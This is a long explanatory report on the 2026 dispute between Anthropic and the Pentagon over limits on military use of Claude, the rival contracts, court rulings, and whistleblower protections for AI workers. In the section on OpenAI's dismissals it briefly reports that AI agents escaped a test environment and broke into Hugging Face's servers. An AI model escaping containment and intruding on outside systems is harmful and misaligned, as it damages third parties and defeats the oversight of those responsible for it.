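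By January 2026 Anthropic's terms already allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The limit on mass surveillance protected only Americans. If the United States had recorded a foreign population's phone calls, as Israel's Unit 8200 did, and used Claude to search them, it would not have violated this limit. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely on grounds of reliability. Amodei told officials that Claude couldn't yet be used in them safely, so a better model might one day remove the objection.

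The money was small for Anthropic, which reportedly spent at least $1.25 billion a month on computing in 2026. The full $200 million would have covered about five days of that spending.

### The emails and the designation

Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. A court disclosure made the emails public at the end of June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*. Amodei argued in them that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law wasn't written for it. He said his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and that he did not mean to second-guess the military. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

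Michael thought Anthropic wanted a veto. He said its leaders told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin read this as an offer to be flexible. Both readings are fair. An exception that requires a phone call is less strict than a flat ban, but a commander in the middle of an operation would still have to wait for the company's permission.

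The dispute worsened because of the January 3 operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, about the model's role in the operation. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use. The court record doesn't show whether the executive's question was about ethics, law or Claude's ability to do the task.

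On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. As Lin pointed out, these threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

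Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the department wanted. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on March 3.

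On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic in a memo as a hostile party that might disable its model during a war. Lin cited the email from Anthropic's filings, not from the record the government compiled. The email suggests that the designation was largely a bargaining tool. Although Michael could answer that the danger lay in Anthropic's terms and would have ended once a deal changed them, new contract language shouldn't have reassured him much if he really feared sabotage.

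### OpenAI's agreement and what both chief executives told staff

OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026). OpenAI had accepted the "any lawful use" wording but maintained that domestic surveillance was already unlawful (Nolan, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, 2026). The company later acknowledged that the deal looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated further restrictions on intelligence agencies.

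Some experts doubted the new restrictions too. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, told The Intercept (2026) that he didn't believe the contract excluded agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). An anonymous former Pentagon official with no publicly known tie of this kind thought that a ban on "intentional" surveillance left an obvious loophole.

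On February 27, the day of the announcement, Amodei sent his staff a 1,600-word memo, which leaked to The Information. He called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said many of its public statements were "straight up lies". He also described its employees as "gullible", though many of them had signed open letters supporting Anthropic. He accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump" and wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and keeping its red lines.

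On March 5, Amodei apologized "for the tone" of the memo and said it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". This left it unclear whether he still thought OpenAI's safeguards were theater. The government also used the leaked memo against him in court, where Michael cited it as evidence of hostility, although Lin found nothing to suggest that officials had known about it when they made the designation.

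Altman's private remarks also leaked. CNBC reported that he told staff at a meeting in early March that operational decisions belonged to the military. He said employees might approve of one strike and disapprove of another, but they didn't get a say in either. These remarks fit OpenAI's contract better than his first announcement did, because a customer who can make any lawful operational decision doesn't need to share OpenAI's principles.

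### How "any lawful use" works

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract to buy AI. The clause permits any use that the government's own law allows.

The department's own lawyers first decide what is lawful. The Justice Department can give its opinion, and a court can overrule them both, but only if somebody sues. People rarely know when an agency is watching them. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national-security lawyer, describes how much the law already allows. Agencies may keep Americans' messages that they collect "incidentally" while looking for foreign targets. They may also buy data about Americans from companies and analyze it in bulk, except for some phone location records. An AI model could read all of it and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

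The rules on autonomous weapons are even looser because they come mostly from a department policy, Directive 3000.09. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate", and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The lawyer consulted for the post considered this reading highly unusual because the opening clause simply permits "all lawful purposes".

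Enforcing limits on military use also requires seeing what the military is doing, which Anthropic could not do on a classified network. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company can't read the department's prompts or alter or shut down a model after handing it over. The version of Claude built for government records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Its two limits were written promises that it had no technical means of enforcing.

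OpenAI said it had better protection. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and have its own staff "in the loop". It argued that cloud-only deployment ruled out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device. But an AI model in a data center can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. Control over the safety software could matter much more if OpenAI may use it to block requests that are lawful but cross its red lines. OpenAI has released too little of the agreement to show whether it may.

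Suppose an agency buys the phone and shopping records of a million Americans and uses an AI model to list those most likely to join a protest. This would almost certainly breach Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic wouldn't know unless someone told it. If the contract instead allowed "any lawful use", the agency's lawyers could conclude that the purchase was legal, so even a company that found out could not claim a breach.

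A company that discovers a breach can protest, sue, or decline to supply the next model. The current model keeps working in the meantime, and a lawsuit over classified operations would be slow and difficult. After what happened to Anthropic, the company would also have to consider whether the government might retaliate. Its most practical safeguard is probably to train the model to refuse certain requests, because the model can refuse even when the company can't see the conversation.

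### What the released contracts contain

The government has also tried to limit refusals by AI systems. Lawfare, a legal publication, described contract language that would stop the systems from refusing requests "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies". The Intercept found a more specific example in the Pentagon's files.

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that all four companies had signed agreements in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each. According to The Intercept, they agreed to build prototypes for uses that included "warfighting" and intelligence, exchange information with the military, and give it forecasts of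 future models' risks. Anthropic therefore started from much the same position as its rivals.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on an updated OpenAI contract labeled P00003. The contract required OpenAI to deliver, among other things, work on "Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

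OpenAI said that the document was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract didn't include it. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then said it was not final and that the correct one would follow at some point. This makes the document weaker evidence than most records that an agency releases. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and no page carried a draft label. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

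The Pentagon wanted the clause, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it. A department spokesman said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract, a narrower denial than OpenAI's, which used the word "never". The February 27 agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the Pentagon redacted all of its text.

There can be legitimate reasons for a low refusal rate. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its questions, presumably because questions about dangerous germs look alarming from a stranger. Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A weapons analyst needs the same kind of allowance. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". The contract gives neither a number nor a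 list of permitted requests, so the phrase could mean anything from that kind of allowance to what Khlaaf describes.

| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI, from February 2026 | Google, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | Uses allowed by Anthropic's policy | Any lawful use | Any lawful government purpose, according to press reports |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | OpenAI says prohibited; critics say only if unlawful | Reportedly not an intended use |
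| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited for lethal warfare | OpenAI says humans stay responsible for force | Reportedly not intended without human oversight |
| Text of the classified agreement | Talks on expansion failed | Partly released, key parts blacked out | Not among the files released by September |

### Google in 2018 and in 2026

In June 2018, Google announced that it would not renew a much more limited contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage program. About 4,000 employees had signed a letter against the project, and some had resigned.

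In April 2026, a year after Google dropped its ban on weapons work, about 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse classified military work. They argued that Google could not know about or stop harmful uses on a classified network. Google signed a classified agreement anyway. The Information reported that the agreement covers any lawful government purpose, though the parties state that they don't intend domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight. Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If so, Google accepted roughly the terms that Anthropic had refused, with the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons included only as a statement of intent.

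The protest was also much smaller than in 2018. About 1 in 22 of Google's 88,000 employees signed the 2018 letter, and fewer than 1 in 250 signed the one in 2026, when the workforce was about twice as large. The comparison is rough because the letters circulated for different lengths of time. Still, Pichai could reasonably expect to lose fewer employees by signing the deal than he would have lost in 2018.

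The earlier protest kept Google out of Maven but didn't end the program. Palantir built the system the military now uses, which ran on Claude for a time. According to a Washington Post report cited by Lawfare, Claude proposed targets in the American campaign against Iran. Anthropic's red lines permitted this as long as a person made the final decision.

### Who should set the limits

The government has a serious argument. Voters choose the president, the president appoints the secretary of war, and Congress writes the laws that both must obey, but nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier can forbid lawful uses, the military has to plan around the opinions of a company's executives, who may change their minds. Officials told Axios that arguing over individual cases with Anthropic was unworkable (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Joel Thayer, who filed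 a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about a tool that soldiers depend on.

Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he replied that a supplier may still say what its product can't safely do, and that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values even when the law allowed its use. He had written in January that democracies needed "a hard line against AI abuses" of their own. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten argued that autonomous weapons could also threaten democracy, because soldiers can refuse an illegal order to fire on protesters, while a robotic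 force that always obeys would remove that check on a would-be strongman.

Altman sided with the government on the principle, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's plans, also worried that companies were making decisions about warfare that belong to states.

The democratic argument explains why the department didn't have to buy Claude. The department had other suppliers, and Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. But the argument doesn't explain why the department also had to try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. It also depends on voters being able to find out what officials do in their name, which is difficult when the uses are secret and the contracts are redacted. Congress could resolve much of the dispute by writing limits on AI surveillance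 into law. Any lawful use would then be subject to those limits, and companies wouldn't need to set their own.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and it has won one case and lost the other.

The law in the California case was aimed at an "adversary" who might sabotage or maliciously subvert a military system. On August 27 Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. She set aside the designation. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

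The second law, from 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) can review designations under it. On September 25 that court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers any person who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever the motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", but it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the judges wrote that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber". They also found that the department had acted over a contract term, not over the company's views. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) quotes them as writing that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must be the ones to balance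 the risks.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was meant for deception and sabotage, not for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning applies to OpenAI and Google, because the majority's reading would let Hegseth treat either company as he treated Anthropic if it tried to enforce its stated limits against the military's wishes. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, raised a similar concern about uncertainty for contractors.

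On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20 Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stays in force until the full court does so.

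Other parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. News reports cited by Lin indicated that the NSA, part of the Department of War, began deploying the company's Mythos model in the spring. But winning in court wouldn't restore the lost contract. Lin wrote that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes. Michael said in September that the department had already moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

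## What protects employees who disclose

The Pentagon had to release its AI contracts because an American law let reporters demand them. No such law covers a deal between an AI company and a Gulf ministry, so the public will usually learn about one only if an employee discloses it. Whether the employee can do that safely depends on what the document shows, who receives it and where the employee works.

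Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, so they may not protect an employee who reveals that her company broke its own principles. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works for a company that has published a principle against selling surveillance tools to governments that jail their critics. She finds a message in which an executive agrees to sell such a tool to an autocracy's interior ministry and admits that the sale breaks the principle. The company has every export license it needs, and the ministry's own law allows the use, so the message isn't evidence of a crime.

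### Securities law

Two federal statutes protect people who report that a company has deceived investors. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after the Enron scandal and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

Sarbanes-Oxley covers companies with publicly traded securities, which now include Anthropic as well as Google. It protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. If the company retaliates, they can complain to the Labor Department and win reinstatement and back pay. Dodd-Frank also covers private companies, but it protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC in writing. Those employees can win double back pay, and if the SEC imposes penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive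 10% to 30% of what it collects. An SEC rule also forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency.

The engineer would need a reasonable belief that the company's broken promise had misled investors about something that mattered to them. This is difficult because courts often treat ethical principles as aspirations that no sensible investor would rely on. Her case would be stronger if the company had repeated the principle in its securities filings, as the former Google employee who complained about drone footage says Google did.

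### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers reports of more than illegal conduct. According to the text on FindLaw, a "covered employee" of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most powerful models) may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The employee may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate.

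These terms are narrow, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could mean most people who work on safety or only a small team. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

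Using a model to find and jail 500 dissidents over two years would almost certainly not meet this definition. Government officials would be directing the model, the arrests would not be a single incident, and imprisonment by itself is not death or serious injury.

The engineer would have more legal protection if the message also showed that the company had broken its own safety commitments. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If the company skipped a security check that its framework requires before sending a model's weights abroad, it would violate California law, and the state's general whistleblower statute would protect any employee who reported the violation to the government. That protection would not extend to reporting the sale to the secret police.

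If the company fired her for a protected report and she sued under SB 53, she would have to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason. A judge could order temporary relief while the case continued, and she could recover her legal fees if she won. However, the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold takes in about every ten minutes.

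SB 53, which Anthropic supported, also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behavior. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. The amended version she signed on March 27, 2026, has no such section, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm Cooley. The bill's sponsor had originally listed four things that AI labs need to do, including "not fire employees that flag risks", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act takes effect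 on January 1, 2027.

New York's general whistleblower law partly makes up for the deletion, because it is in some ways broader than SB 53. The law, reproduced in Greater Rochester Chamber's *NYS Whistleblower Protection Act*, covers contractors and former employees and protects reports of any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. Workers may report to a supervisor or a public body, including a member of Congress, but usually have to give the employer a chance to fix the problem first. They can skip that step if, for example, the danger is imminent or they expect the company to destroy evidence. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay and, for willful retaliation, punitive damages.

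If the engineer worked in New York, she could argue that a tool for hunting dissidents endangers public safety. The statute doesn't specify whether people in another country count as the public, and a court might well decide they don't.

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). In November she announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

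### The federal bill

Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. It would protect AI workers nationwide who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. According to Policy Soup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill also covers contractors, and workers could report internally or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court if the department didn't act. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies and adds that no contract could waive these rights.

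The bill went to a Senate committee and was still there in mid-2026. In June, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues, writing in August, considered this the best chance of a vote. Congress had passed neither version by then.

Even if Congress passes the bill, the engineer would have to show more than that the company broke its own principles. The bill's "national security" wording might cover her if she had evidence that the ministry planned to pass the model to China. Congress could also weaken her current protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, which could include SB 53's protections, depending on the draft's final wording.

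### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, Europe's main AI law, since August 2, 2026. Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act that summer but did not change its general start date, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to apply it to AI.

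A worker can report inside the company, to a national authority, or to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and normally to report back within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An employer that punishes someone who has made a protected report must prove that it had another justified reason. National courts decide compensation.

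An engineer in Paris would still need to report a breach of EU law for the directive to protect her. The AI Act bans some kinds of surveillance technology, such as databases of faces scraped from the internet, but it mainly governs AI that companies sell or people use in Europe. A sale to a Gulf ministry probably falls outside it. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, explains that the AI Office can assess a concern even when nobody has broken the law. The office would keep the engineer's name confidential, but the directive might not protect her if her employer worked out who she was.

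### A manager, a regulator or a newspaper

| Law | Manager | Regulator | Newspaper | What the engineer's message would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Yes, at public companies | Yes | No | The company misled investors |
| California, including SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | A violation of law or a catastrophic risk |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes, usually after telling the employer | No | A violation of law or a danger to public health or safety |
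| Federal AI bill (a proposal) | Yes | Yes | No | A violation of law or a danger to health, safety or national security |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | In limited cases | A breach of EU law |

A manager can sometimes stop the deal, but may have approved it and will know who complained. But an early written complaint gives the engineer evidence that the company knew of her concern before it fired her.

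If an employee suspects a crime, going to a regulator is safer. But LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, so even an official who shared her concerns about the sale might do nothing.

Going to a newspaper could do more, because the company's employees and customers can object to conduct that no regulator can punish. Google's Dragonfly and Anthropic's Gulf memo both became public through the press. Yet none of the American laws in the table protects an employee who goes to a reporter, and the First Amendment restrains the government, not a private employer. The EU directive protects public disclosure if the worker has already reported the breach and seen no proper action within the time the law allows. It also protects her if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that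 reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or allow evidence to disappear.

### What the companies' own rules allow

Contracts can restrict the engineer further. A confidentiality agreement prohibits disclosing secret information, while a non-disparagement agreement prohibits criticism, even true criticism based only on public facts. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Meta is still enforcing a similar agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, nine years after she left.

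In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Whistleblower laws didn't protect them, they wrote, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. The engineer falls outside these laws for the same reason.

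OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, defines misconduct as including violations of company policy as well as law. If the published principle counts as a policy, she could report the sale to a manager, to the compliance team or through an anonymous line, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate. It makes the same promise to anyone who goes to an outside authority in good faith, even without telling the company first. On paper, OpenAI therefore protects her where the statutes probably don't, though she might find it hard to enforce a company policy in court.

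OpenAI handles "AI safety concerns" less formally. Its compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and the company says this is not a formal investigation. If senior executives had approved the sale after a proper discussion, the review could end there.

The policy also lists media leaks as misconduct. For staff in the EU, an appendix describes the limited cases in which the law may protect public disclosure. Under another appendix, staff in the UAE may report to the Emirati police or public prosecutors, among others, and OpenAI may have to reveal their identity to the authorities in an official investigation. If an engineer in Abu Dhabi thought OpenAI was helping the government censor its citizens, every local authority on that list would be part of the same state. She would be wise to write to an American agency, which she could still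 do.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report violations of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Earlier that year, it had acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained such terms. A lawful sale to a ministry may not count as a safety concern, though, and permission to criticize the company doesn't include permission to hand over documents. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, but it also requires them to keep company information confidential.

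### The case for confidentiality

The companies have good reasons to keep most internal material secret. A leaked training method can save a rival expensive research. Details of how a company guards its model weights would help anyone who wanted to steal them, including a foreign intelligence service.

Employees also argue more honestly when they expect privacy. Facebook's staff described the worst dangers of its China plan in an internal document, and Google's lawyers were blunt about Project Nimbus. If employees expected every such document to reach a newspaper, they would probably stop writing them, and executives would make the same decisions with less warning of the risks.

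These arguments support some kinds of secrecy much better than others. News that a ministry has bought a model does not let anyone copy it. A report to a regulator need not expose secrets to competitors, and federal law gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The argument about candor is good, but it is weaker when executives ignore the candid advice. None of these arguments justifies a lifelong ban on criticizing the company, because a confidentiality agreement already covers its secrets.

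### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026, citing trust. In July, OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and he and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

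On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They denied telling The Information, a technology news site, about concerns over the monitoring of a new model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access, and urged it to keep its commitment to let outside auditors work inside the company.

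Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

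OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work depends on "a high degree of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons.

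Outsiders can't tell which side is right. Privacy may prevent OpenAI from saying more, and Wang doesn't dispute that she had access to the email account involved in the accusation. But OpenAI's general explanation would fit careless handling of secrets and careful work that embarrassed the company equally well.

Korbak's account also points to a gap in SB 53. The law protects reports to officials, managers and certain colleagues, but not to METR, even though OpenAI had brought it in. If OpenAI did fire Korbak for what he told METR, he might have no claim under SB 53 unless he had raised the same concerns internally.

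Retaliation is hard to prove even when an employee uses the right channel. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. SB 53 eases this problem by making the company prove its reason, but only after the employee has shown that she made a protected report.

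### The British claim against Google

An AI engineer in Britain argues that protesting to colleagues can also be whistleblowing. Booth (2026) reports in *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested* that he handed out flyers at Google DeepMind's London offices that accused Google of supplying military AI to "forces committing genocide". He also emailed colleagues about Google's decision to drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and urged them to join a union. He says he lost his job the previous September, after Google concluded from his meetings with a manager that he had resigned. He denies resigning.

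Google DeepMind replied that his account "does not accurately reflect the facts". The company reportedly maintains that it wouldn't fire anyone for expressing opinions in line with company policy, or treat unionized workers differently.

British law protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. The engineer may have to persuade a tribunal that his flyers contained information, not just an accusation, and that giving them to colleagues counted as telling his employer. Both look difficult to prove, especially since the press had already reported Google's Israeli contracts and its change of policy.

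He also argues that Google discriminated against him for believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. British equality law protects some philosophical beliefs, so he could win on that ground even if the tribunal decided that he wasn't a whistleblower.

### How companies trace leaks

An employee who goes to a newspaper mostly has to rely on staying anonymous. OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives it a news article, and it searches internal documents, Slack messages and email for the same information. It then suggests possible sources by showing who had access to the matching files and channels. The story comes from The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

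The method can be powerful because access lists narrow quickly when a reporter uses several documents. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and an article draws on three documents that 200, 60 and 40 of them could open. If access were random, the expected number of people able to open all three would be

5,000 × (200/5,000) × (60/5,000) × (40/5,000) ≈ 0.02.

Anyone on all three lists would therefore look very suspicious, but access isn't random. A project manager or an executive's assistant may be able to open everything, and three different people may have supplied the three documents. An innocent employee could easily look guiltier than the actual sources.

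Similar searches could identify people who report internally. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify who used their anonymous channels. Journalists can paraphrase a leaked document to hide its wording, but that does little against a search based on who had access to it. If only six people had received the executive's message about the ministry, the company could probably find the engineer without AI.

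## Ways to test and enforce a company's commitments

A leaked message can show that a company has broken its word, but someone still needs the power to make the company stop. Securities law, export controls, corporate charters and human-rights standards all offer some of that power, though lawmakers and companies designed most of them for other problems. This section follows one case through them.

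Suppose a publicly traded American AI lab says on its website that nobody may use its models for mass surveillance. It then sells a model to an autocracy's interior ministry, which uses it to transcribe and search the whole population's phone calls. The contract allows "any lawful use", and the country's law permits the surveillance. The model runs on American chips in a data center near the capital, and the country's sovereign wealth fund owns 1% of the lab. An employee has leaked a message in which an executive admits knowing what the ministry planned to do.

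### When a broken promise is securities fraud

If the lab repeated its promise to investors, the sale might expose it to a fraud case from the SEC or from people who bought the lab's shares before the truth came out. Those shareholders have to prove that the lab made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. The SEC doesn't have to prove a loss, and for some charges it only needs to show carelessness.

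Ethical promises are often too vague to be false. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, who had promoted the company's ethics code, resigned over breaches of it. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them, because such a code is "inherently aspirational" and doesn't amount to a claim that everyone obeys it. The lab's exact wording would therefore matter a great deal:

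- "We respect human rights" is an aspiration, and a court would almost certainly dismiss a case based on it.
- "We don't allow mass surveillance" describes a rule. It is misleading if executives were secretly granting exceptions while the lab repeated it.
- "No customer uses our models for mass surveillance" is a claim of fact, and the sale makes it false.

The lab made the second kind of statement, so its shareholders would have an arguable case. The lab's warnings about risk might give them a stronger one. In 2021 the same appeals court revived a suit alleging that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had failed to disclose in its filings a privacy flaw it had already found. Alphabet settled for $350 million. The lab would be open to a similar suit if it warned investors that customers "could" misuse its models when it knew that one already was.

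The former Google employee's SEC complaint about drone footage relies on this area of law because Google's federal filings included the policies it allegedly broke, according to a Washington Post story reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

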